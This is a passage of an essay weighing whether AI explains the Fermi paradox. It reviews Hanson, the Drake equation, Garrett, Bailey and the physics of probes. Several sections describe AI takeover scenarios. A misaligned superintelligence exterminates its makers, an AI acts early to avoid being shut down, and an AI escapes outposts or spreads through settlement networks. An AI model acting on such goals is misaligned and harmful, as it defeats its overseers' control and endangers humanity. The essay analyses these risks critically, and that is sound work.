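# Could Artificial Intelligence Be the Great Filter?

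## What a Great Filter is and what AI would have to do to be one

The Great Filter is the step or steps that stop almost all dead matter from giving rise to a civilization that visibly spreads through space. The economist Robin Hanson named the idea and gave it its usual form in *The Great Filter* (1998). He observed that the visible universe holds about a billion trillion stars and that none of them shows any sign of an advanced civilization, so something must stop almost all of them from producing one that humans could see. The obstacle may lie in the distant past, for example in the chemistry that produced the first cells. It may also lie ahead, in something that technical civilizations do to themselves, and artificial intelligence (AI) is one of the candidates.

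### Fermi's question

At lunch in Los Alamos in the summer of 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York where everybody was. They knew at once that he meant extraterrestrials. Eric Jones published the three men's recollections in *Where Is Everybody?* (1985). York remembered that after asking the question, Fermi estimated the probability of Earth-like planets, of life on such planets, and of humans given life, as well as the likely duration of high technology. By those estimates, visitors should have come long ago and many times over. York had a much hazier memory of Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that technological civilization might not last long enough to achieve it.

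The phrase "Fermi paradox" now refers to the conflict between the many places where civilizations could have arisen and the absence of any sign of them. The idea owes more to Michael Hart than to Fermi. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, found no use of the phrase in print before 1977 and traced the argument to a 1975 paper by Hart. Hart argued that intelligent beings elsewhere would have colonized the Galaxy, so their absence here means they do not exist. In 1980, Frank Tipler extended the argument to self-replicating machines of roughly human intelligence, which he thought could cover the Galaxy in under 300 million years.

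Gray denies that there is any paradox. Hart's argument assumes that interstellar travel is feasible and that colonists would fill the Galaxy quickly, settle Earth, and stay for millions or billions of years. Any of these assumptions could be false. This is a fair objection to Hart's conclusion, but I doubt it resolves the puzzle.

 

*Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), a reply to Gray, frames the puzzle more broadly as whether other intelligent species would be detectable at all, whether or not they travel between stars. Any observable trace of technology would count, such as a radio signal, waste heat or a large artificial structure. Astronomers call these traces technosignatures.

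### Hanson's chain of steps

Hanson argues that life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and that competition would carry at least some descendants of a technical species to the stars even if most of them preferred to stay at home. Within a million years or so they might be turning asteroids into solar collectors or enclosing whole stars, which would change how those stars look from a distance. The stars and galaxies in view look natural. So, he infers, nobody in the part of the universe whose light has reached Earth has got that far. He sets out the path they would have had to follow:

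1. the right star system, including organic compounds
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple cells, which have no nucleus
4. complex cells, which have one
5. sex
6. bodies made of many cells
7. large-brained animals that use tools
8. humanity's present stage
9. a colonization explosion

Hanson did not intend the list to be complete, and the argument does not depend on its details. If p₁ is the chance of passing the first step, p₂ the chance of passing the next one given the first, and so on, then the share of star systems that complete the path is

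P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The expected number of expanding civilizations is P times the number of stars. Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, counts more than 10²⁰ visible stars that are billions of years old, but no visible interstellar civilizations. P therefore cannot be much larger than 1 in 10²⁰.

A single step with odds of 1 in 10²⁰ would be enough, and so would ten steps with odds of 1 in 100 each. Hanson's 1998 essay considers eleven steps: about nine hard biological steps, the right kind of planet and star, and a last step in which humanity either succeeds or destroys itself. If each step cuts the number of candidates by a factor of 100 on average, together they cut it by a factor of 10²², enough to cover all the stars in the visible universe.

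The fossil record is a poor guide to how hard the biological steps were, for a reason Hanson illustrates with locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly every attempt runs out of time. In the rare successful attempts, the average times are 0.0096, 0.075, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, so the 10-hour and 100-hour locks cannot be told apart. Life on Earth is a successful attempt, so a long gap between two evolutionary innovations may mark a step as hard, but it does not show whether the odds were one in a hundred or one in a trillion.

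### Early and late filters

An early filter lies in the steps that humanity has already passed. A late filter is the part of the Great Filter that comes after a species reaches roughly humanity's present stage. Both can exist at once, and the trade-off between them is what makes the subject uncomfortable. The empty sky fixes the size of the whole product, more or less, so every factor of ten that turns out not to lie in the past has to lie in the future. Hanson gives the arithmetic: if even 10 percent of the filter, measured in factors of ten, is still ahead, humanity has less than a 1 percent chance of starting a wave of colonization. (Ten percent of twenty factors of ten is two factors of ten, or 1 in 100.)

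In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile. If life had started independently on two planets of one solar system, its origin could hardly be the rare event, and the filter would have to come later. Vertebrate-like fossils would be far worse news than bacteria, because they would rule out most of the biological steps as the filter. Hanson's *Seeing ANYTHING Other Than Huge-Civ Is Bad News* applies the same reasoning to aliens more advanced than humans. If they exist but have not visibly expanded, the obstacle lies above their level, and humanity has yet to face it. Only a huge, visible civilization would be good news, because it would mean that the filter as a whole is smaller.

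To find past steps that could be the Great Filter, Bostrom looks for transitions that happened only once and took a very long time. The origin of life may qualify, and so may the complex cell, which took about 1.8 billion years to evolve from simpler ones and, as far as anyone knows, did so only once. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) instead pick out, as a conjecture, the genetic code and symbolic language, because each needed a code and the machinery for reading it to emerge together.

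Other researchers doubt that there were any hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose a model without them, in which the timing of human origins depended on when Earth's environment became suitable. If they are right and most Earth-like planets go through similar changes, much of the filter moves into the future. If such changes are rare, the filter stays in the past but is geological rather than biological. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends hard steps partly because they offer the simplest explanation of the Fermi paradox. That defence does little to locate the filter, because a late filter would also explain the paradox. A further difficulty is that observers only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved, which is the starting point of anthropic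 reasoning.

### The Drake equation

About a decade after Fermi's lunch, the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down a chain of factors much like the one York remembered. It estimates N, the number of civilizations in the Galaxy whose signals are detectable at a given time:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

- R is the number of suitable stars that form in the Galaxy each year.
- f_p is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
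- n_e is the average number of habitable planets around each star with planets.
- f_l is the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins.
- f_i is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves.
- f_c is the fraction of intelligent species that come to emit detectable signals.
- L is the number of years for which a civilization's radio emissions remain detectable.

Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, point out that observations constrain only three of the Drake equation's seven terms, so the equation can yield almost any number. It also ignores distance. Their own model follows planets through four stages, from no life to a "Space Age", and estimates the probability that a signal would have reached Earth during the roughly 65 years that humans have been able to receive one. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median probability is under 0.42,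 and it falls below 0.06 if other planets take about as long as Earth did to pass through the stages. If those figures are right, radio silence is hardly surprising and needs no Great Filter to explain it. But the model assumes that each planet evolves independently and that no civilization settles other planets, so it doesn't address Hanson's puzzle, the lack of visible expansion.

A late filter enters the equation through L, and the astronomer Michael Garrett's case for AI as the filter rests on that term. But a short L does not necessarily mean that a civilization died, because a healthy one that replaced its radio transmitters with cables would also have a short L. Hanson also points out that the usual form of the equation contains the probability of reaching the next stage for the earlier steps but a duration for the last one, which assumes that a civilization never returns once it is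 gone. Anyone who uses a short L to explain the silence has to defend that assumption separately.

### Four conditions for a technological filter

Very few of the things that could destroy one civilization could destroy nearly all of them, and Bostrom uses this to narrow the candidates for a late filter. He thinks the most plausible one is a technology that virtually all sufficiently advanced civilizations eventually discover and whose discovery leads almost universally to existential disaster. This description contains three conditions, and the lack of any sign of alien civilizations adds a fourth. AI would have to meet all four to be the main late filter.

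*Universality* means that almost every technical civilization develops the technology, whatever its biology or politics. A climate disaster from burning coal would fail this condition, because some inhabited planets presumably have little coal.

*Near-certainty* means that the technology ruins almost every civilization that develops it. Asteroid strikes, though not a technology, would not meet this criterion, because some civilizations would be lucky and could go on to fill the Galaxy.

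The share of civilizations AI would have to destroy to be the Great Filter depends on how many reach humanity's present stage. If a million have reached it, a technology that destroys 90 percent of them leaves 100,000 free to expand. To leave only one, it would have to destroy about 999,999. If only ten had made it through the earlier biological steps, destroying 90 percent would be enough. Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million escapes nuclear war or ecological disaster, and even that would leave most of the filter unexplained. A Great Filter must therefore be far more lethal than a technology needs to be to count as a serious danger to humanity. A technology with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone would be an appalling risk, but it would explain almost nothing about why we see no alien civilizations.

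*Permanence* means that neither the victims nor any successors recover and try again. Rome and the Maya cities fell, but Bostrom notes that a thousand-year delay matters little when some planets are billions of years older than Earth. A species on such a planet could collapse a thousand times and still have reached Earth hundreds of millions of years ago.

*Silence* means the disaster leaves behind nothing that expands and can be seen. An engineered pandemic would meet this condition because a virus cannot build anything after its hosts die out.

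Bostrom's formula does not include silence. This omission doesn't matter for most of the existential risks he lists, which include superbugs, asteroids and superintelligent AI with destructive goals.

The same conditions apply to proposals that don't involve AI. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026), for instance, suggests depopulation as the filter ahead. Depopulation would be silent enough, but the conditions of permanence and near-certainty look harder to meet. Any group that kept having children would eventually make up most of the population, so the decline would have to overtake every such group on nearly every planet.

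### Four outcomes that people run together

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish between extinction, existential catastrophe, civilizational collapse and a failure to expand visibly. Extinction is the death of every member of the species. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. Civilizational collapse is a large, lasting loss of population, production and political order that falls short of extinction. The Great Filter strictly requires only a failure to expand visibly, which can happen without any disaster.

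| Example | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Collapse | Failure to expand visibly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fall of Rome | No | No | Yes, in one region | No, only a delay |
| A permanent world dictatorship that forbids spaceflight | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A pandemic that kills everyone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A flourishing species that stays at home | No | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Self-replicating machines that kill their makers and spread | Yes | Yes | No | No |

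The dictatorship resembles one of Bostrom's examples, a global totalitarian regime that uses surveillance and mind control to prevent revolution permanently. Such a regime would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

A species that stays at home is harder to classify. Whether its choice is a catastrophe depends on whether one thinks most of the future's value lies among the stars or cares mainly about how well the species' members live. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) summarizes two proposals of this general kind. Landis suggested that colonization might spread patchily and leave large regions empty. Haqq-Misra and Baum suggested that civilizations that grow too fast collapse, while sustainable ones expand slowly or not at all. Both proposals have to meet the near-certainty condition because, as Bostrom says of the idea that everyone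 stays at home, a single expansionist civilization would be enough to fill the Galaxy.

The machines in the last row distinguish AI from pandemics and bombs. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals other than those its makers intended. A misaligned superintelligence might destroy humanity and then use the matter and energy of other star systems to pursue its goals. Oesterheld, in *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse*, considers uncontrolled AI a poor explanation of the Fermi paradox because the AI could colonize space by itself and would then be a spacefaring civilization.

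## The case that AI ends technical civilizations within 200 years

Michael Garrett, director of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics in Manchester, makes a detailed case for AI as the Great Filter in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He assumes that other technical civilizations arise in the Milky Way and that all of them develop AI, and later superintelligence, early in their technical history. He then asks how long they last.

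### Two dangers and a race

The first danger arises before AI becomes superintelligent. Rival groups within a civilization put AI into their weapons to outdo one another. AI makes decisions so quickly that a conflict could escalate far beyond what either side intended. If AI also takes part in real-time defence decisions, the result could be a global thermonuclear war, which Garrett expects would end both the civilization and its AI.

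A civilization that survives this stage goes on to build a superintelligence. Garrett supposes that ordinary AI may need its makers to keep it running, but that a superintelligence would not and would improve itself too fast for anyone to oversee. Living beings use a lot of energy and space, so a superintelligence whose goal was efficient computation might have no reason to keep them. It could kill them quickly, for example by engineering and releasing a deadly virus. Garrett doubts that merging with the machines would save anyone, because bodies need complicated maintenance, process information slowly and cope badly with harsh environments.

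Both dangers are greatest while everyone lives on one planet. Settling others would spread the risk, but Garrett thinks it would come too late. Progress in AI depends largely on computation and data, whereas spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and the harsh conditions of space. By some predictions superintelligence is a few decades away, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or even centuries. He expects AI to advance faster than space settlement in every technical civilization.

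He reasons that if the disaster has to strike before a civilization settles other planets, the civilization can send radio signals for only about 100 to 200 years, which gives his value for L. This is a judgement about timing based on Earth, the only example available, and he did not derive it from a model of war or AI. Powerful broadcast transmitters came to dominate Earth's radio signature around 1930, so on Earth the period would end between 2030 and 2130.

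### One or two civilizations at a time

Garrett puts his value for L into the Drake equation. He sets the product of the three astronomical terms at 0.1 per year and the product of the three biological and social terms at 0.1, which gives

N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

For L between 100 and 200 years, N is 1 to 2.

The first 0.1 is the number of habitable planets that form in the Galaxy each year, taken from *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (Prantzos 2020). The Galaxy has formed about eight stars a year on average over its history. Prantzos counts a tenth of them as suitable, because they live long enough for intelligence to evolve and are not so dim that a habitable planet would have to orbit very close in. About 20 percent of suitable stars have a planet of roughly Earth's size in the right range of orbits. The product is 0.16, and he uses 0.1. He calls the planet fraction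 optimistic, although including red dwarfs, which are small and dim, would multiply the number of planets by 10 to 20.

The second 0.1 is the chance that a habitable planet produces life, then intelligence, then technology, and there is no comparable evidence for it. Garrett says astronomers often assume a value this high, while biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude lower.

By his figures, a new civilization appears in the Galaxy every 100 years. The average number present at any time is the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long they last. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, there will be one or two in the Galaxy on average.

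Garrett finds this consistent with the failure of radio searches. Two civilizations placed at random in the Galaxy would typically be about 57,000 light-years apart by Prantzos's formula, so both would be gone long before a signal from one could reach the other. Most radio telescopes also cover only a small patch of sky at a time, and Garrett thinks that finding so few transmitters would require an instrument that covers nearly the whole sky at once.

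But he also says that radio leakage like Earth's would be extremely hard to detect even from nearby stars. If so, the searches would probably have found nothing even if the Galaxy had far more than two civilizations, and we can infer little about L from their failure.

Garrett proposes strict global regulation of AI, introduced soon, and the settlement of other planets. If AI destroyed one population, the rest could survive and learn from the failure. Distant outposts could also serve as isolated places to test advanced AI. He thinks the regulation may be impossible to achieve, because countries have different priorities, some would be tempted to bend the rules, and AI research is spread so widely that oversight would be hard.

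### Bailey's process of elimination

Mark Bailey, who chairs the Department of Cyber Intelligence and Data Science at National Intelligence University, had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023). He wrote the paper for US intelligence professionals and reached his conclusion by ruling out alternatives to AI.

He first considers the idea that life or Earth-like planets are rare. He says this violates the Copernican principle, the principle that we should treat Earth as a typical planet of its kind.

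Next come natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. Here Bailey warns about anthropic bias, the distortion that arises because people can only study the history of a planet on which people survived. Let P(C) be the probability that a catastrophe happened and P(Q) the probability that humans would exist despite it. Then the probability that the catastrophe happened, given that humans exist, is

P(C | humans exist) = P(Q) × P(C) / (1 − P(C) + P(Q) × P(C))

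Suppose that half of all Earth-like planets suffer an enormous impact and only a tenth of those still produce observers. Observers will then find traces of such an impact on about 9 percent of the planets they live on, although 50 percent of all Earth-like planets were hit.

Bailey infers that natural disasters are less likely to be the filter, but the formula implies that they are a better candidate than they appear if the record understates how common they are. His stronger evidence is a 2019 estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the annual chance of human extinction from all natural causes is below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

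That leaves disasters of our own making. Bailey sets climate change aside as too slow, because he thinks a filter would have to strike before an intelligent species had time to respond. He considers nuclear weapons an unlikely filter because humanity has already survived them, deterrence discourages their use, and they are difficult to build. His leading candidate is AI, because it is spreading fast and nobody fully understands it. He compares advanced AI to a second intelligent species and notes that the Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans arrived.

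This kind of argument is only as good as each dismissal, and two of them ignore the bias that Bailey himself describes. Everyone who asks how often life begins lives on a planet where it did, so Earth's example cannot show that it begins often. Likewise, everyone who looks back on the Cold War survived it, whatever the odds were. (Garrett, for his part, makes an AI-triggered nuclear war one of his two main dangers.)

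Bailey also uses the doomsday argument, which is based on a person's place in the order of human births. He assumes you are roughly the 60 billionth human, which is far more likely if 100 billion people will ever live than if humanity spreads into space and the total reaches 10¹⁸. Starting from even odds, he puts the probability of expansion at about 0.1 percent. However, his calculation uses a total of 10¹⁴, and the 10¹⁸ he states would give about 1 in 10 million. With either figure, the argument counts against any very long future and gives no reason to single out AI as the cause of an early end.

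Bailey recommends that governments consider a global moratorium on some forms of AI research. He wants the United States to lead the effort and its intelligence agencies to study the risk with allies. He also organized an AI safety symposium, which brought together 65 experts from universities and the intelligence community, according to National Intelligence University's *Academia and Intelligence Community Discuss AI Safety*.

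### Other causes of the same silence

Anything that makes L short would produce Garrett's result. *Galactic-scale macro-engineering* (2014) notes that long before AI became a popular explanation, many people thought that young civilizations might destroy themselves soon after learning to send signals into space. Depopulation would also make L short, and Dougan (2026) adds in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* that machines would stop working once their makers had died out.

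*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) makes assumptions that amount to a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year that a civilization falls silent. At that rate, half of all civilizations have fallen silent after about 700 years, and only one in 10²⁴ is still communicating after 56,000 years. A modest annual risk can therefore produce an enormous filter if it persists.

A short L can even come from success. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, replaces L with the time τ during which humans could detect a civilization's technology:

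τ = (1/α) × ln(K_max / K_min)

Here α is the technology's growth rate. K_min is the level at which it becomes detectable across interstellar distances, and K_max is the level beyond which it relies on methods our instruments cannot detect. Garrett assumes that technology improves a millionfold between the two. If it doubles every five years, τ is about 100 years, and for a machine civilization that doubles its technology in under a year, τ could be less than 20 years.

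He again multiplies 0.01 by 100 to 200 years and gets one or two detectable civilizations. In this scenario, however, civilizations that stop being detectable have not died. They may be abundant and long-lived, and have moved on to technology we cannot see. The same arithmetic and radio silence therefore fit both extinction by AI and a flourishing future with it.

In *SETI's blind spot*, Garrett (2026) admits that old beacons or megastructures could remain detectable for much longer, and recommends looking for waste heat, which any large use of energy gives off. The newer version therefore explains the missing radio signals better than it explains the missing megastructures.

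L does not have to be short if technical civilizations rarely arise. Prantzos points out that different combinations of the biological factor and L give the same N. The table keeps his figure of 0.1 habitable planets a year and varies the other two factors.

| Share of habitable planets that produce a technical civilization | Average lifetime L | Civilizations at one time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 200 years | 2 |
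| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 years | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 million years | 2 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10 billion years | 1 |

The last lifetime is about the age of the Galaxy, so in that row no civilization needs to have died.

### How deadly AI would have to be

Garrett's values also imply how lethal AI would have to be, although he does not do the calculation. What follows is arithmetic on his figures. At 0.01 civilizations a year, over the Galaxy's roughly 10 billion years, the Milky Way has produced

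0.01 × 10,000,000,000 = 100,000,000 civilizations

If 100 million technical civilizations have arisen in the Galaxy, and any one that survived and expanded would by now be visible throughout it, then fewer than about one in 100 million can have done so. Even a survival rate of one in a million would leave 100 expanding civilizations.

Few would have started too recently to reach us. A probe moving at 1 percent of the speed of light could cross the Galaxy's disk in about 10 million years, according to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. Only 100,000 of the 100 million civilizations would be younger than that.

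Garrett's scenario also requires AI to destroy civilizations quickly. To cut 100 million civilizations to one within 200 years, AI would have to destroy about 9 percent of the remaining ones every year. At the annual risk of 1 in 1,000 in the biotechnology example, the same reduction would take more than 18,000 years, which would give a civilization a long time to leave its home planet.

Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, knows of no single hazard that would be almost completely lethal at the same stage of development on virtually every habitable planet. He proposes that the filter combines many dangers, and that the number of survivors falls as a power of the number of dangers faced. Alfred Lotka found this pattern in the number of papers scientists publish. With Lotka's numbers, though, it would take about 7,700 dangers to reduce the survivors to one in 100 million. If each danger independently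 killed half of those facing it, 27 would be enough. AI could be one of the 27, but it would account for only a small part of the filter.

The figure of 100 million civilizations could be too low. In *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, Frank and Sullivan (2015) count every technical species that has ever existed, regardless of how long it lasted. They estimate that the Milky Way has 60 billion planets in habitable zones, the regions around stars suited to life, and they include stars that Prantzos leaves out. Multiplying their estimate by Garrett's 0.1 gives six billion civilizations, so no more than about one in six billion could survive AI.

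Suppose that only one habitable planet in a billion produces a technical civilization. Prantzos's rate gives about one such civilization in the Galaxy's history. That one could be us, so no late filter would be needed. Frank and Sullivan's planet count gives about 60, and a filter that stopped 59 of them would be enough.

No observation so far rules out such low odds. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) cites published estimates that would make a second civilization unlikely anywhere in the observable universe. Garrett chose the optimistic value of 0.1 to show that N would be small even then, but that choice also produces the 100 million civilizations that AI would then destroy.

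### Would every species build AI first?

AI would also have to stop all 100 million species, a condition that is hard to meet. If one species in a million never built a superintelligence, or spread to the stars before building one, 100 would escape.

Garrett argues from Earth's experience that all technical civilizations will probably misjudge the effects of AI badly, because the pace of technological change is unprecedented in the history of science. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that the word "probable" is "so soaked in our own outlook", and a reader commented below the article that Garrett seems to assume his conclusion. The reader is largely right, because Garrett starts by assuming that technical civilizations develop AI and superintelligence as a matter of course.

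Still, some version of the assumption is plausible. Any species that builds rockets has a use for automated calculation, and *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) holds that self-replicating probes cannot work without AI. A species that refused to build any AI might therefore never spread, so it would not count as an exception. The exceptions that matter are species that build AI good enough to run a probe but stop short of superintelligence, and nobody knows how far apart those two levels are.

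*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* notes that a filter is irrelevant to the Fermi paradox if it comes after a civilization launches self-replicating probes, because the probes are already on their way. Garrett compares the timing of AI with that of a self-sustaining settlement of living beings, which is about the slowest way to leave a planet. Machines need no life support, can lie dormant for long periods, and can fail in large numbers without ending the project. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* calculates that a 10-kilogram probe would need 4.5 × 10¹³ joules to reach 1 percent of the speed of light, about as much energy as sunlight delivers to one square kilometre near Earth in nine hours. Building a probe that could start an industry on arrival is much harder than launching it, but a civilization might do so well before it had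 a self-sustaining settlement on another planet.

Progress in AI and progress in space technology are also linked. Garrett expects AI to be a key tool for settling space, and AI companies are now planning to build there. In June 2026, SpaceX presented a satellite that would carry about 120 kilowatts of AI computing, ahead of an application for up to a million such satellites. A million would draw about 120 gigawatts. These commercial plans may produce little. But if demand for AI leads industry to expand into orbit, the gap between the two technologies could shrink during the period when Garrett's argument requires it to stay wide.

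Some species on other planets might settle space before they build superintelligence. A species on a smaller planet would need less fuel to reach orbit, and one with a second habitable planet nearby would have a stronger reason to leave its own.

Rivalry may be more common than these accidents of geography. Peacock argues that organisms generally tend to pollute their surroundings and exhaust their resources, so self-destructive behaviour is unlikely to be unique to humans. Evolution by competition would plausibly produce competitive species on other planets too. But Peacock adds that cooperative tendencies sometimes counterbalance the destructive ones. Among 100 million cases, even occasional exceptions would leave some survivors. In his 2025 paper, Garrett himself expects growth rates to vary across the Galaxy with biology, culture, AI design and deliberate decisions to limit development.

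His remedies have the same problem. If regulation or early settlement could save even 1 percent of civilizations, a million would have survived. So either the remedies almost never work, or AI is not the main late filter.

### Other planets as a refuge

A settlement on Mars that could survive without supplies from Earth would protect its inhabitants from the first of Garrett's two dangers, as long as the nuclear war or engineered virus stayed on Earth.

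Settling space would offer much less protection against a superintelligence that tried to follow the settlers. Another reader of Centauri Dreams remarked that if humans could reach a space colony, a superintelligent AI would get there first, since machines can withstand greater acceleration. The AI might not need a spacecraft, because a radio signal reaches Mars in under half an hour and a settlement's networked computers would be an obvious target for hostile software.

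Testing AI on remote outposts has a related weakness. Distance can contain a system that is unable to copy itself across space or persuade someone to carry it, but the systems that most need testing might be able to do either. The tests would also have to finish before anyone on the home planet built the same system, and Garrett expects superintelligence to arrive well before humanity has a lasting presence on other planets.

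If a superintelligence cannot cross space, a civilization can survive it by founding a small independent settlement in space, and out of 100 million civilizations some would probably have done so in time. If it can cross space, the settlers are not safe, but then AI fails the silence condition unless the superintelligence chooses to stay at home. Garrett grants that machine civilizations would be especially well suited to space travel, but he takes the absence of Galaxy-spanning ones as further evidence of a filter.

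## Whether AI that outlived its makers would be visible

The main objection to AI as the Great Filter is that an AI that killed its makers and kept going would itself be a technological civilization. If it spread through the Galaxy, it would be as visible as its makers would have been, and the empty sky would be just as hard to explain.

Prompted by a remark from Robin Hanson, Gregory Lewis set out the objection in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong in 2012. (UFAI is "unfriendly AI", which remakes the world into something worse for its makers.) *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, his version of the argument for newcomers, relies on the observations that nobody sees an unfriendly AI in the sky and that none has wiped out humanity. Both would be surprising if civilizations like ours usually fell to such AIs. The second is weaker evidence, because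 if an AI had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to observe it.

In 2014, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reduced the objection to the claim that either the Great Filter is early or AI is hard to build. He reasoned that an AI could easily colonize the universe, so the filter must stop civilizations before they build one. If AI is easy to build, humanity is nearly there and must already have passed the filter, but if it is hard, some other disaster could come first.

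If AI is fairly easy to build, it would take a strange coincidence of timing for something else to destroy civilizations just before they built it, since different species would presumably discover dangerous technologies in different orders. The closer humanity comes to superintelligence without meeting this other disaster, the less time is left for it to happen.

Armstrong's premise concerns what an AI *could* do. Most replies to him grant that and deny that it *would*.

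### What a probe would need

Probes would have had enough time to spread throughout the Galaxy, so travel time is not the argument's weak point. Hart calculated in 1975 that probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could do this in as little as 650,000 years, with an upper limit of 2 million, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). Tipler's estimate for self-replicating machines is much longer, at 300 million years, but that is still only 3 percent of the Galaxy's age. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) treats the mismatch between the time needed to spread and the Galaxy's age as one way of stating the paradox.

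*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) extended the argument to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does, and to automate any task they can do. An acorn, for example, is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns, and the smallest acorns weigh about a gram. At the other extreme, Robert Freitas designed a 500-tonne replicator in 1980 that would take 500 years to copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on a 30-gram replicator, including the AI and the manipulator arms.

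Most of the probe's mass is fuel for braking. A launcher at home can supply the speed, but the probe has to carry its own means of stopping. For a rocket,

Δv = c × tanh[(I/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here Δv is the speed to shed, c is the speed of light, m₀ is the mass before braking and m₁ is the mass that arrives. I is the specific impulse, a measure of how much push the fuel gives for its mass. I/c is 0.567 for antimatter, 0.0843 for nuclear fusion and 0.0397 for nuclear fission. To deliver 30 grams, a probe would need these masses:

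| Speed to shed | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 0.08 kg | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 80% of light speed | 0.2 kg | 14 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 99% of light speed | 3 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | 2.9 × 10²⁴ tonnes |

The last entry is heavier than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore use fission only for probes at half the speed of light, and round the mass up to 35 tonnes. They admit that their claim to be conservative is weakest here, because they assume the engine extracts 90 percent of the available energy. At 50 percent, which they say current reactor designs could exceed, the same formula gives about 3,500 tonnes.

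Armstrong and Sandberg think it would take roughly six hours of the Sun's energy output to begin colonizing the entire reachable universe. Accelerating a 35-tonne probe to half the speed of light takes about 5 × 10²⁰ joules, not far short of what humanity uses in a year, but six hours of the Sun's output could launch some 17 billion such probes if none of it were wasted. Armstrong and Sandberg also calculate that civilizations in millions of other galaxies could have reached ours by now.

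This makes it harder to argue that humanity just happens to live in an empty galaxy. It also means that AI would have to stop a larger share of civilizations to be the filter. On Garrett's figures, fewer than one in 100 million civilizations in the Milky Way can have survived and expanded. If a million other galaxies had each produced as many civilizations, early enough to reach us, the limit would be about one in 100 trillion.

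Within one galaxy, probes can travel far more slowly. The 10-kilogram probe that Sergey Ivliev considers in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a 2026 preprint, would move at only 1 percent of the speed of light. His figure of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules covers only the energy of motion, but braking would add little, because at that speed the rocket equation adds only about 29 percent to the mass, even with fission. (Fitting a working fission engine into so small a craft is another matter.)

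Ivliev imagines one launch a year for 10,000 years, enough to send one probe to each of the roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years. If each successful probe then built two or three more from local materials, there would be a million to a billion probes within a few million years. Ten thousand probes need to double only 17 times to pass a billion.

A self-copying probe might not still work when it arrived. At 1% of the speed of light, it would take 10,000 years to travel 100 light-years, and it would then have to build another probe out of rock. Nobody has built anything close to that. Such a probe may be impossible, but in that case distance would keep every civilization at home whether or not it built AI, so AI would not be the filter.

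Fast probes might also arrive with little warning. If an AI set out from a million light-years away at 99 percent of the speed of light, the first light from its expansion would reach Earth only about 10,000 years before the probes did. That could explain why nobody sees an expansion approaching. But it doesn't support the idea that AI is the filter, because the more such expansions there have been, the stranger it is that none has disturbed Earth in four billion years.

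### AI that dies with its makers

The simplest reply is that the AI doesn't survive either. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* argues that either superintelligence destroys itself along with its makers or humanity is the first species in the Galaxy to come this far. It favours the second option.

AI that has not yet become superintelligent could easily stop working once its makers die. If AI-controlled weapons started a nuclear war, or someone used an AI to design a pathogen, and no engineers survived, the power stations would fail and the data centres would shut down. This is Garrett's first danger, and it leaves nothing behind that could expand. But here AI only makes an older kind of disaster more likely, and to be the Great Filter, that disaster would still have to kill nearly everyone on nearly every planet with a civilisation.

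A superintelligence is less likely to make this mistake. It would die with its makers only if it could kill them all and did so before it could run its own mines, chip factories and power stations. An AI that planned ahead would have good reason to wait. On a single planet, it is quite believable that an AI would misjudge, or act in a hurry because its makers were about to shut it down. It is much less believable that this would happen on nearly every planet. If one AI in a thousand outlived its makers and then spread, Garrett's 100 million civilizations would have produced 100,000 expanding AIs.

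### AI that stays at home

Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in 2024 that AI need not obey the laws of evolution and so might have no urge to expand. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* objects that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers would hardly lose all interest in expansion afterwards.

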